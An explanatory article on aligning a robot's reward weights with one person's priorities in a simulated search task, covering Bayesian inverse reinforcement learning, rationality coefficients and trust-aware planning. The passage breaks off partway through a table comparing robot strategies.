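# Aligning a robot's reward function with one person's values, and the effects on trust and team performance

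## What does it mean to align a robot with one person's values?

In research on human-robot teams, value alignment means making a robot weigh the goals of a task as its human partner does. The problem arises whenever a task's goals conflict. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that sets a patient's exercises. Some patients will accept more pain to recover faster, while others would rather recover slowly with less pain. A robot that makes the same trade-off for everyone will suit some patients badly.

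Much of the evidence on what happens when a robot adopts its partner's priorities comes from one group at the University of Michigan and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The group built its simulations and experiments around a single task.

### The search task

The participant plays a soldier in a video game who searches a town for gunmen, one site at a time. Before each search, a drone scans the site and reports a threat level, the probability that the site holds a threat. A recommending robot then advises the soldier either to send for an armoured robot as protection or to go in without it, but the soldier decides. The armoured robot takes time to arrive, but a soldier who goes in without it is injured if a gunman is inside.

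In the conference paper *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), waiting for the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, and an injury takes away 5 points of health. A mission has 40 sites. In the version described in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), participants had 25 minutes, and 23 of the sites held a threat. Someone who sent for the armoured robot every time would spend about ten of those minutes waiting, while someone who never did would meet 23 gunmen unprotected and lose 5 points to each. The participants knew that they should protect the soldier and finish quickly, but nobody told them how many seconds a point of health was worth.

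The task has three machines that participants could easily confuse. The testbed comes from an earlier experiment, reported in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). After feedback from that experiment's participants, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues told participants in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) that the drone only scans and that a separate "intelligent agent" makes the recommendations. They asked them to rate their trust in that agent alone. They also displayed the expected search time with and without the armoured robot, so that participants could work out a decision for themselves.

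### Reward functions and reward weights

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes for an agent, and the agent chooses its actions to make the expected score as high as possible. In the search task the score for each site is

$$R = -w_h \times (\text{health loss}) - w_c \times (\text{time loss})$$

The reward weights $w_h$ and $w_c$ represent how much each goal counts. They add up to 1, so the health weight, written $w$ from here on, is enough to describe a person's values. A person with a health weight of 0.8 puts the remaining 0.2 on saving time. The robot's reward function has the same form, but its designers chose its weights, which may differ from the person's.

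For their simulations Bhat and colleagues made an injury cost 10 and the delay cost 10. Take a site with threat level $d$. Sending for the armoured robot brings the delay for certain, so the expected reward is $-10(1-w)$. Going in without it brings an injury with probability $d$, so the expected reward is $-10wd$. Protection is the better choice when the first number is higher than the second, which works out as

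$$w > \frac{1}{1+d}$$

At a threat level of 0.7, the threshold is a health weight of about 0.59. For a person with a health weight of 0.4, the expected reward is −6 with protection and −2.8 without it, so this person goes straight in. For a person with a weight of 0.8, it is −2 with protection and −5.6 without it, so this person waits for the armoured robot. Both have the same scan and neither has made a mistake, so a robot that gives them the same advice will be wrong for one of them.

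A health weight of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, favours saving time in practice. At that weight, $d$ would have to be above 1 to pass the threshold, which is impossible for a probability. A person who cares equally about health and time therefore never chooses protection while there is any chance that the site is empty, because the delay is certain and the injury is not. Designers might set a robot's health weight to 0.5 to favour neither goal, but if the robot maximises only the immediate reward, it will recommend going in unprotected at every such site.

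Above 0.5, a person's health weight determines how much danger they will accept. Protection becomes worthwhile at a threat level of two thirds for someone with a weight of 0.6, one quarter for someone at 0.8 and one ninth for someone at 0.9. People with quite different weights can still behave alike for long stretches, because the simulated drone's readings cluster around 0.1 for an empty site and 0.9 for an occupied one. At those two readings, everyone with a weight between about 0.53 and 0.91 makes the same choices, and their choices differ only at readings in between.

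All of these figures assume equal penalties for injury and delay. If the penalty is $H$ for an injury and $C$ for the delay, the threshold is $C/(C+dH)$. At a threat level of 0.7, doubling the injury penalty to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.59 to about 0.42. In the experiments with people, the game fixed the losses in health points and seconds, but each participant decided how to weigh one against the other. The formula $1/(1+d)$ therefore shows how the threshold changes with the threat level, but not the exact point at which a real participant should switch.

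### Task priorities without a correct answer

Bhat and colleagues use "value alignment" for the degree to which goals match within a task. In this sense, a person's values are the reward weights they bring to that task, expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. A health weight of 0.8 shows caution about a simulated soldier in a timed game, but we can infer very little from it about the player's moral outlook. Other researchers use "values" more broadly. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, gave people the Schwartz Portrait Value Questionnaire, which covers ten general values such as security, benevolence and achievement. Findings about one kind of value may not apply to the other.

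The search task also has no true reward function for the robot to discover. By contrast, the Scout Exploration Game in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) does have one. The participant commands three robot scouts that look for a safe path across an unknown map while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Before play starts, the researchers assign the commander one of seven sets of weights for these goals as the mission, and the scouts have to infer the weights from the commander's feedback. The researchers can then check the scouts' estimate against the assigned weights.

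In the Michigan task, each person decides how to weigh health against time. Researchers can learn these priorities from a slider the person sets before each mission and from the person's choices at the sites, which a robot can use to infer the weights as it goes. A robot is aligned if its weights match the person's, whether or not those priorities are good for the mission.

In this task, matching the weights is also enough for value alignment. Bhat and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that equal reward functions guarantee alignment here because the person and the robot choose from the same two actions. That guarantee no longer holds when the person and the robot do different jobs. For such cases, Bhat and colleagues point to a "driver's test" for robots that Brown, Schneider and Niekum proposed in 2020.

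### Robots that recommend and robots that act

Most earlier work on value alignment assumed that a robot does the job while a person watches and corrects or interrupts it when it goes wrong. Yuan's scouts are close to this pattern. Only the scouts act in the world. They propose moves, the commander accepts or rejects them, and the scouts then carry on by themselves.

The robot in the search task makes recommendations but doesn't act on them, so its weights, right or wrong, affect the outcome only if the soldier follows its advice. Bhat and colleagues therefore give the robot a model of how trust changes and how likely the person is to follow a recommendation at a given level of trust. They found that most earlier work on alignment lacked such a model.

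### Trust, agreement, reliance and performance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or acting on its advice. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour, but other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people also rely on a system to reduce their workload, to avoid risks or to find out what it can do. Because reliance depends on more than trust, a change in reliance is weak evidence of a change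 in trust.

Agreement is simpler than either. A trial counts as an agreement when the person does what the robot recommended, and the Michigan researchers count agreements out of 40. This count can include trials in which the advice changed nothing. In the worked example, a person with a health weight of 0.8, at a site with a threat level of 0.7, will send for the armoured robot with or without advice, but the trial still counts as an agreement if the robot recommends doing so. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the general objection that a count of matches does not show how the advice influenced the person's decision. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used a procedure in which the decision takes several steps. If a participant first commits to a choice, then sees the advice and chooses again, the difference between the choices shows what the advice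 did. In the search task, the participant sees the scan and the recommendation and chooses only once, so there is no earlier choice to compare.

Researchers often confuse well-calibrated trust with appropriate reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that they have measured both by counting how many times people follow an AI system's predictions. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In the search task, whether advice is correct depends on the person. At the same site, "Send for the armoured robot" is good advice for the player at 0.8 but bad advice for the player at 0.4.

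Bhat and colleagues measured trust and willingness to rely on the agent separately. After every site, participants rated their trust in the recommendations on a slider from 0 to 100. After every mission, they completed a nine-question trust scale and six items about their willingness to rely on the agent. Those six items measure a stated intention, which is the step just before reliance in Lee and See's chain.

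Performance also has two meanings. Measured performance is the sum of the percentage of health left and the percentage of time left, each multiplied by the weight the participant gave it on the slider beforehand. A mission that ends with 90% of health and 20% of the time remaining scores 76 for a participant who set the health weight at 0.8, and 48 for one who set it at 0.4. The score therefore measures how well the team did according to that participant's priorities. Perceived performance is the participant's rating of how well the mission went, which the researchers took from a standard workload questionnaire. It can change even when the measured score does not.

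### Why researchers assumed a benefit

The idea that a robot should share its partner's priorities is intuitive and has theoretical support. In their review of research on trust between people, Lee and See list benevolence, the degree to which the trusted party's motives match one's own, among the main foundations of trust. They also argue that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. Bhat and colleagues give three more reasons to expect a benefit. Earlier studies had found that agents that adapt to people can improve performance. People may also see adaptation as responsiveness and trust the agent more. Finally, shared values may help make a machine partner morally acceptable.

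Most researchers in the field were working on how to get a robot to learn a person's goals from demonstrations or stated preferences. If the person's reward function is by definition what the robot should maximise, a robot that learns it better is a better robot, so the question of whether alignment is beneficial rarely arises. It does arise when the person is part of a team. In their 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues grant that alignment raises a person's own reward when that person is considered alone, but point out that nobody knows whether one member's personal priorities are the best ones for the team's task.

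A few earlier experiments came close to this question. In *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, Verberne, Ham and Midden asked 61 people to rank comfort, energy efficiency and speed as driving goals, and then to judge descriptions of cruise-control systems. Some participants read about systems that shared their ranking, and the others read about systems that reversed it. Shared goals raised trustworthiness ratings from 3.95 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. This difference was modest and significant only on a one-tailed test, but the effect on acceptability was clearer. The participants read descriptions of the systems' priorities and did not drive, whereas a person who works with a robot has to infer its priorities from what it does.

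Mehrotra and colleagues used a scenario closer to the search task. Their 89 participants took advice from five agents before entering a building to save a hostage, and each agent was written to express values more or less similar to the participant's own. The manipulation failed because people rated another agent as more similar to themselves than the one designed to be most similar. Still, how similar an agent seemed correlated with how much people trusted it, at 0.46. Similarity may produce trust, or people may assume that an agent they already trust has values like their own.

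Yuan and colleagues tested a working system with 135 participants, comparing ways of explaining the scouts' proposals. The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups, so the experiment did not compare an aligned robot with a misaligned one. Trust did not differ between the groups, and the researchers left the effect of alignment on task performance for later work.

Xi Jessie Yang, the senior member of the Michigan group, called the group's work "the first attempt to examine" whether value alignment benefits trust and team performance. The claim is too strong for trust alone, since Verberne, Ham and Midden had already varied shared goals and measured trustworthiness. It is easier to defend for a study that measures both trust and team performance, and compares a robot that changes its reward weights to match its partner's while they work with robots that keep their own weights.

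## How can a robot learn a person's priorities from their choices?

A robot has to estimate its partner's reward weights before it can match them. In the search task, it does this using a record of what it advised at each site and what the participant then did. Inferring a reward function from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed the variant that the Michigan group uses. This method combines prior knowledge with the person's actions to give a probability distribution over all the candidate reward functions, rather than only the one that fits best.

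### The belief and its update

The search task has only one unknown, the person's health weight $w$. The robot's belief is therefore a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, high where a weight is probable and low where it is not. After each site the robot goes through the candidate weights and works out how probable the participant's choice would have been if that weight were the true one. It multiplies its old belief in each weight by this probability, then rescales the curve so that it again adds up to 1:

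$$b_{i+1}(w) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid w, \text{advice}, t)\; b_i(w)$$

Here $b_i$ is the belief before site $i$ and $t$ is the participant's trust, a number between 0 and 1. The update shifts probability toward the weights under which the choice was likely.

Bhat and colleagues take the mean of the belief as the robot's estimate. Their adaptive learner robot uses that estimate as its own health weight. Their non-adaptive learner keeps a fixed weight of its own and uses the estimate only to predict the person and to judge whether its advice served them. The mean is a reasonable summary because the reward formula is linear in $w$, so the option that scores best at the mean weight also scores best on average over the whole belief. But the mean hides uncertainty. A robot that gives even odds to 0.4 and 0.8 has the same estimate, 0.6, as a robot that is certain of 0.6.

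### How probable is each choice?

The update needs a model of how people choose. Bhat and colleagues assume that with probability $t$ the participant simply does what the robot recommends. Otherwise the participant ignores the advice and decides alone, usually but not always picking the option with the higher expected reward. If $p$ is the probability that someone deciding alone would pick the recommended option anyway, then

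$$P(\text{follow}) = t + (1-t)\,p \qquad\qquad P(\text{reject}) = (1-t)(1-p)$$

For $p$ they use a softmax, which gives each option a probability in proportion to the exponential of its expected reward. For an option $a$ and its alternative $a'$,

$$p_a = \frac{e^{\kappa E[R(a)]}}{e^{\kappa E[R(a)]} + e^{\kappa E[R(a')]}}$$

The number $\kappa$ is the rationality coefficient. At zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows the person picks the better option more and more reliably. With the simulation's penalties of 10 for an injury and 10 for the delay, the probability that someone deciding alone sends for the armoured robot works out as

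$$p_{\text{protect}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10\kappa\,[\,w(1+d)-1\,]}}$$

where $d$ is the threat level. The square bracket is zero when $w$ equals $1/(1+d)$, the threshold for protection, and there the person is equally likely to go either way. Far from the threshold, mistakes are rare. At a threat level of 0.7, a person with a health weight of 0.8 sends for protection 97% of the time if $\kappa$ is 1, but only 59% of the time if $\kappa$ is 0.1.

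There are two justifications for using exponentials. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from a person who settles for good enough. If we know only how far the person's average reward falls short of the best possible, the softmax is the distribution that adds no further assumptions, and a larger shortfall means a lower coefficient. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how economists reach the same formula by assuming that the person always takes the best option, but that an observer can't see everything that makes it best. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the person's choices look like a softmax to the observer.

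The two accounts use the same formula but explain an odd choice differently. The first treats it as a mistake that good advice might have prevented, while the economists' account attributes it to a reason that the robot couldn't detect. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their routes, makes the more general point that two methods can predict identical behaviour even when "reward" means something different in each.

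### A worked update

Suppose a robot considers only two health weights, 0.4 and 0.8, and gives them equal probability. The threat level is 0.7 and the rationality coefficient is 1. The robot is a non-adaptive learner with a health weight of 0.5, so it advises going in without protection.

A person at 0.4, deciding alone, would go in unprotected with probability 0.961, and a person at 0.8 would do so with probability 0.027. Putting these probabilities into the formulas above gives the following results.

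| What the person does | Probability if $w$ = 0.4 | Probability if $w$ = 0.8 | New belief in 0.4 | New belief in 0.8 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the advice, $t$ = 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.487 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Rejects the advice, $t$ = 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.097 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Follows the advice, $t$ = 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.513 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Follows the advice, $t$ = 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.903 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

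A rejection raises the probability that the weight is 0.8 from 0.50 to 0.96, whatever the level of trust. Trust multiplies the probability of rejection by the same factor, $(1-t)$, for both weights, so it cancels when the robot rescales its belief. In the model, a person who rejects advice must have been deciding alone, so the choice reflects their own priorities.

Acceptance is harder to interpret because the person may have wanted to go in unprotected anyway, or may have gone along with the robot out of trust. The probability of 0.4 rises to 0.66 at a trust level of 0.5, but only to 0.52 at a trust level of 0.9, so the robot learns less from acceptance when trust is high.

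What a robot can learn from a person's choices depends on what the person does when they don't follow its advice. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) distinguish two possibilities in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*. In the disuse model, which the table assumes, a person with low trust ignores the robot and follows their own judgement. In the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Bhat and colleagues used the reverse-psychology model in their 2022 experiment, with probability $t$ of following a recommendation and $1-t$ of rejecting it. Neither probability depends on the health weight, so no number of choices could reveal it under that model. Switching to the disuse model made learning possible, but a robot using it will mistake a participant who defies it out of irritation for someone with firm priorities.

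### Why a trusted robot learns little from compliance

It takes more acceptances to match the effect of one rejection when trust is higher. With the same two weights, threat level and advice, and trust held fixed at 0.5, five acceptances in a row move the belief towards 0.4 about as far as a single rejection moves it towards 0.8. With trust fixed at 0.9, it takes 33 acceptances, and a whole mission has only 40 sites.

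The slow learning does most harm when the robot is wrong about someone who trusts it. A person with a health weight of 0.8 and a trust level of 0.9 would reject the unprotected advice at roughly one site in ten. On average they would follow it about nine times first, and after nine acceptances the robot would give the wrong weight, 0.4, a probability of 0.71. The rejection, when it came, would repair most of the damage by raising 0.8 to 0.91. In the meantime the soldier would have gone into nine dangerous sites unprotected, against the person's own priorities, and each of those trials would count as an agreement. (In practice trust would probably not survive that many injuries, and rejections would come sooner.)

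The robot also has to know how much the person trusts it. A mistake about trust has no effect after a rejection, since $t$ drops out, but it matters after an acceptance. Suppose a person's trust is 0.9 and the robot estimates it at 0.5. After ten acceptances, the robot would give 0.4 a probability of 0.998, when the evidence supports only 0.73, because it would mistake deference for a shared wish to save time.

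Some of the slowness is harmless. Once an adaptive learner has estimated the weight correctly, the person accepts its advice because they agree with it, and there is little left to learn. But the robot can't easily tell from acceptances alone whether the person agrees with its advice or is following unsuitable advice out of trust.

### Where the belief starts

Bayes' rule updates an existing belief, so the learning algorithm needs a starting belief, called a prior. In the 2024 conference paper, Bhat and colleagues tried two. The uninformed prior was uniform, with every health weight from 0 to 1 equally probable. For the informed prior, they used choices from their 2022 experiment, in which 45 participants had searched 100 houses each. They ran the learning algorithm on those choices, starting from a uniform belief, and formed an "average" distribution to represent people in general. This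 distribution leaned towards saving health.

Bhat and colleagues took this prior to be accurate because the earlier participants came from the same population and used the same testbed. The match was close but not exact, because participants in 2022 were told that the armoured robot would take about 10 seconds to deploy, compared with about 15 in the later experiments. They also point out that their participants were fairly homogeneous, all students at one university, and that a good prior would be harder to build for a more varied population.

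An informed prior helps people who resemble the group but slows learning about those who don't. In the two-weight example, the robot might instead start with a probability of 0.9 that the person's weight is 0.8 and 0.1 that it is 0.4. If the weight is really 0.4 and the person follows the unprotected advice every time, then at a trust level of 0.5 the robot needs four acceptances before it considers 0.4 the more likely weight. At a trust level of 0.9, it needs 23.

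In this task, a uniform prior is a strong assumption about people. It puts half the probability on weights below 0.5, and with equal penalties a person in that range wouldn't prefer protection at any threat level. At a threat level of 0.7, it implies that about 59% of people would rather go in unprotected. Its mean is 0.5, so an adaptive learner starts out advising as if the person leaned towards saving time. In the 2023 pilot study, Bhat and colleagues used the same uniform distribution to set the weights of the robots that didn't adapt, so those robots kept that starting point for the whole mission.

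An adaptive learner's estimate can move quickly from its starting point. With a uniform prior over the full range, a threat level of 0.7 and a coefficient of 1, a single rejection of advice to go without protection moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.78. If the robot considers only the immediate reward, it will then recommend protection at any threat level above about 0.28. A single acceptance of the same advice instead moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.43 at a trust level of 0.5, and to 0.49 at a trust level of 0.9.

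### When the rationality coefficient is wrong

This fast learning is reliable only if people rarely choose against their own priorities. Bhat and colleagues gave the person in their simulations a coefficient of 1, but a real participant's coefficient is unknown. If the true coefficient is 0.1, a person with a health weight of 0.4, deciding alone at a threat level of 0.7, sends for protection 42% of the time, even though going in unprotected suits them better. After one such choice, a robot that assumes a coefficient of 1 gives a weight of 0.8 a probability of 0.96. If it assumed 0.1, it would give that weight a probability of only 0.58.

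Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this problem in simulated grid worlds, where the robot had to infer how much a person valued squares of different colours. They found that overestimating the person's rationality coefficient damages learning much more than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the robot assigns to that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises, so a single mistake can lead the robot to reject the true reward function. If the coefficient is set too low, the robot is only slower to become confident in its estimate. They recommend guessing low when in doubt.

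Ghosal and colleagues also tested a way to estimate the coefficient instead of guessing it. They gave each person a known reward function, watched how reliably the person acted on it, and fitted the coefficient to that behavior. In the search task, this would mean telling participants how many seconds a point of health is worth and having them play a few sites using that value. In a study with seven people, the researchers made demonstrations difficult to give, and the robot learned from them better with fitted coefficients than with a default of 1. The sample was small, and the researchers concede that it may be hard to get people to act on a reward function that isn't their own.

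The robot can also guard against slips by modeling them separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which people follow the softmax 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. In the worked example, this lowers the probability that the value is 0.8 after a rejection from 0.96 to 0.92. The difference is small for one choice, but it stops the robot from treating a wrong key press as overwhelming evidence.

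*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that an error of any size in the coefficient does not harm what a softmax learner infers. The coefficient and the size of the rewards enter the formula only as a product, so halving one and doubling the other leaves every choice probability unchanged. A learner with the wrong coefficient therefore recovers rewards that are too large or too small, but in the right proportions.

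That reassurance doesn't apply to the search task, where the size of the rewards is fixed. Both penalties are 10 and the weights must add up to 1, so an error in the coefficient distorts the estimated health weight. Suppose a person with a health weight of 0.8 and a true coefficient of 0.5 searches many sites, all with a threat level of 0.7. A robot that assumes a coefficient of 1 will settle on a health weight of 0.69. It will then advise going in unprotected at threat levels up to 0.44, although this person wants protection from 0.25 upwards. If the true coefficient is 2, the same robot's estimate rises to the top of the scale.

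The *Survey* states that nobody can identify the coefficient without a known reward function for calibration, so the robot would need one to learn the coefficient along with the weight. In the search task, the fixed penalties could serve as that function, and choices at several threat levels would in principle distinguish a careless person from one who is near the threshold. But the researchers chose the equal penalties, and a participant may weigh the outcomes differently. If a participant minds an injury twice as much as the penalties imply, the robot would again have to fit several unknowns to one pattern of choices.

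### Priorities and beliefs about danger

Even unlimited data from a perfectly consistent person may fit more than one reward function. Researchers call this the identifiability problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward function that scores every outcome the same makes any behaviour optimal, and that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes which option is best. Bhat and colleagues exclude both cases by fixing the penalties and the sum of the weights, but two different weights may still lead to the same choices.

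At the drone's usual readings, near 0.1 and 0.9, people with quite different weights prefer the same options, so the robot could not tell them apart if they always chose the better one. The softmax model assumes that people sometimes choose the worse option, and the robot can tell them apart by how often they do. At a reading of 0.1, a person with a weight of 0.6 deciding alone sends for needless protection 3% of the time, and a person with a weight of 0.8 does so 23% of the time. The robot's inferences therefore depend on the softmax describing mistakes correctly, which is the part of the model with the least support. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated learners that assumed softmax behaviour when the person was irrational in some other way, such as looking only a few steps ahead. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. A learner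 with the correct model could handle the irrationality and sometimes even benefit from it.

It is harder for the robot to distinguish what people want from what they expect. Someone who sends for the armoured robot may care a great deal about injuries, or may think the site is more dangerous than the drone reports. The softmax depends on the health weight $w$ and the threat level $d$ only through $w(1+d)$, where $d$ should be the danger as the person sees it. A person with a health weight of 0.8 who accepts a reading of 0.7 makes the same choices as a person with a weight of 0.76 who puts the danger at 0.79, or one with a weight of 0.88 who puts it at 0.55. Because the robot assumes that everyone accepts the reading, it will estimate a weight of 0.8 for all three.

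More generally, Rawat and Rust show that choices alone can't determine both preferences and beliefs, because there are more unknowns than choice probabilities to fit them to. Researchers must assume one to learn the other. In professional tennis, for example, economists can safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they have used serves to infer what players believe about their chances. The Michigan method instead assumes that the person holds the belief given by the drone, and infers the preference.

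How much damage can a wrong assumption do? In the worst case, a lot. Skalse and Abate prove that if a learner is even slightly wrong about how the person expects actions to turn out, nothing guarantees that the inferred reward function will be close to the true one. Their theorem covers every possible reward function, however, and they note that a restricted set may escape it. The search task is very restricted. For a person at 0.8 who accepts the drone's readings, only weights between 0.76 and 0.88 could produce the same choices at every reading from 0.1 to 0.9. Any other weight would require the person to see a danger above certainty or below zero. Confusion about beliefs can therefore shift the estimate in this task, but it can't turn a cautious person into a reckless one. (This holds for a known coefficient. If that is uncertain too, the range widens.)

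Fitting the coefficient does not help with every bias. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it improved learning from people who were short-sighted, but it worked no better than the default for optimists, who overestimate the chance of a good outcome. Optimists' errors about the odds are consistent rather than random, so a single number for noise can't represent them.

An estimate that mixes a person's priorities with their beliefs predicts their choices well until the beliefs change. If a participant has been sending for protection because they doubt the drone, and the drone then proves accurate at site after site, they will begin to go in unprotected. The robot will wrongly infer that they now care less about the soldier's health.

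### More goals and more actions

With two goals, a single weight describes a person's priorities, and each further goal adds another. Bhat and colleagues say that their method extends to more goals but needs more computation. If the robot checks 100 values for each weight, it has 100 candidate reward functions with two goals, up to 10,000 with three and up to 100 million with five. Rawat and Rust describe the same exponential growth in the number of situations a planner must consider. This matters because the learner has to solve the person's decision problem again for each candidate.

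The choice model can handle more than two actions by adding a term to the softmax for each extra option. Judging the advice is harder, because the robot can no longer compare the action it recommended with a single alternative. Bhat and colleagues expect people with many options to use rules of thumb or settle for one that is good enough, so it is no longer obvious what counts as a successful recommendation.

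Newer methods need less computation. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) keep a full probability distribution over reward functions in problems as large as two Atari games, learning directly from pixels. Giving up the distribution makes even larger problems feasible. Barnes and colleagues, cited by Rawat and Rust, fitted a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

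Those trips came from many travellers, but a robot learning one person's priorities can pool data across people only to build a prior. In the search task, it gets 40 choices per mission, each between two options. The more the person trusts the robot, the less it learns from most of these choices.

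## How does a robot plan around a person's trust?

A robot learns little from a partner who trusts it, but that partner is more likely to act on its advice. Each recommendation in the search task influences what the participant does at the current site and changes how much they will trust the next recommendation. A robot that ignores the effect on trust may save 15 seconds at one site but lead the participant to disregard its advice for the rest of the mission.

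### Trust as the state

Bhat and colleagues put both effects into a trust-aware Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model for planning a sequence of choices. It specifies the possible states, the actions, the reward for each action and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. In their 2024 conference paper, the state is the participant's trust, a number $t$ between 0 and 1. The actions are the two possible recommendations, and the reward is the weighted sum of health and time losses. Since the robot only gives advice, it also needs a trust-behaviour model to predict whether the person will follow a recommendation. It uses the same model as for learning, in which the person complies with probability $t$ and otherwise decides alone.

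The robot finds its plan by value iteration, which works backwards from the last site. At site 40 there is no later advice to protect, so the robot picks the recommendation with the best expected reward at that site. At site 39 it also counts the value of the trust that each recommendation is likely to leave behind, and so on back to the present. Bhat and colleagues write this as

$$Q_i(t,a) = E[R_i(a)] + \gamma \sum_{t'} P(t' \mid t, a)\, V_{i+1}(t') \qquad\qquad V_i(t) = \max_a Q_i(t,a)$$

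Here $a$ is the recommendation at site $i$, $V_i(t)$ is the value of arriving there with trust $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The expected reward $E[R_i(a)]$ accounts for the chance that the participant ignores the recommendation. The drone has not yet scanned the later sites, so the robot plans for them using prior threat information that the participant doesn't have.

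The robot's planning state includes only the soldier's trust, not the soldier's remaining health or the time left, so the plan treats an injury to a nearly dead soldier like any other injury.

### How trust rises and falls

The probabilities $P(t' \mid t, a)$ come from the trust model in Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). They designed it to match earlier experiments, which found that trust depends on its previous level, that failures usually change it more than successes do, and that it stabilizes as a person gains experience with the same machine.

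Their model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. $\alpha$ is a running total of good experiences with the robot, and $\beta$ is a running total of bad ones. The predicted trust is the mean of the curve, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A success adds a gain $v_s$ to $\alpha$, and a failure adds a gain $v_f$ to $\beta$. The gains and the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ from person to person.

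Suppose that $\alpha$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 4, so trust is 0.60, and that a success adds 1 to $\alpha$ while a failure adds 2 to $\beta$. Trust rises to 7/11, or 0.64, after a success and falls to 6/12, or 0.50, after a failure. The failure lowers trust by almost three times as much as the success raises it.

With more experience, the same events change trust less. At 60 and 40, trust is again 0.60, but a success raises it only to 0.604 and a failure lowers it to 0.588. In the long run, trust settles at a level set by the robot's success rate and the two gains. With these gains, trust in a robot whose advice succeeds at 80% of sites settles at about 0.67. The imbalance reverses when trust is low. At 2 and 8, a success raises trust from 0.20 to 0.27, while a failure lowers it only to 0.17, because it has little room to fall.

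Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had monitored four simulated drones with imperfect threat detectors for 100 trials, rating their trust after each one. The model used a person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang gave them only the robot's performance history, not the behavioural data they can also use. In the 2022 search experiment, where the advice involved a trade-off between health and time, Bhat and colleagues found that the model had a larger error of 0.127.

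In both datasets, some people did not fit the pattern. "Oscillators" had trust that swung too quickly to predict, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Planning around trust achieves little with disbelievers, since good advice hardly raises their trust. The model also assumes that the robot's ability stays constant, which is not true of a robot that learns. A participant may forgive early bad advice from a robot that has visibly improved, but the running totals still count those early failures in full.

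### What counts as a success?

With the drones, a success was a correct detection, but advice in the search task has no such standard. Bhat and colleagues therefore count a recommendation as a success if, given what was actually in the site, the recommended action earns at least as much reward as the other action would have, calculated with the person's own weights. A robot with different values can lose the person's trust under this rule, because it may recommend the action that earns less reward by the person's weights.

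The simulation sets equal penalties of 10 for injury and delay. Suppose the robot advises going in unprotected and a gunman is inside. For a person with a health weight of 0.8, the weighted penalty is 8 for the injury and would have been 2 for the delay, so the advice failed. For a person with a health weight of 0.4, the penalties are 4 and 6, so the advice succeeded even though the gunman shot the soldier. If both people started with trust of 0.60 and the gains above, the first person's trust would fall to 0.50 and the second's would rise to 0.64.

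With these penalties, the rule depends only on whether the person's weight is above or below 0.5. Above 0.5, advice succeeds when it matches whether a threat is present. Below 0.5, advice to go in unprotected always succeeds and advice to wait for the armoured robot always fails. The trust model therefore treats people with weights of 0.6 and 0.9 alike, and the difference affects only the robot's predictions and its plan.

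The rule also scores advice by its outcome rather than by what the robot could have known. At a threat level of 0.3, protection is the right choice in expectation for a person at 0.8, but the site will be empty seven times out of ten, and the advice will then count as a failure.

### Three robots and their weights

The robot uses health weights to judge whether its advice succeeded, to predict what the person will do, and to plan what to recommend. The strategies that Bhat and colleagues compared differ in whose weights the robot uses for each of these tasks.

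| Strategy | Judging success | Predicting behaviour | Planning advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | Robot's own | Robot's own | Robot's own |
| Non-adaptive learner | Learned from the person | Learned from the person | Robot's own |
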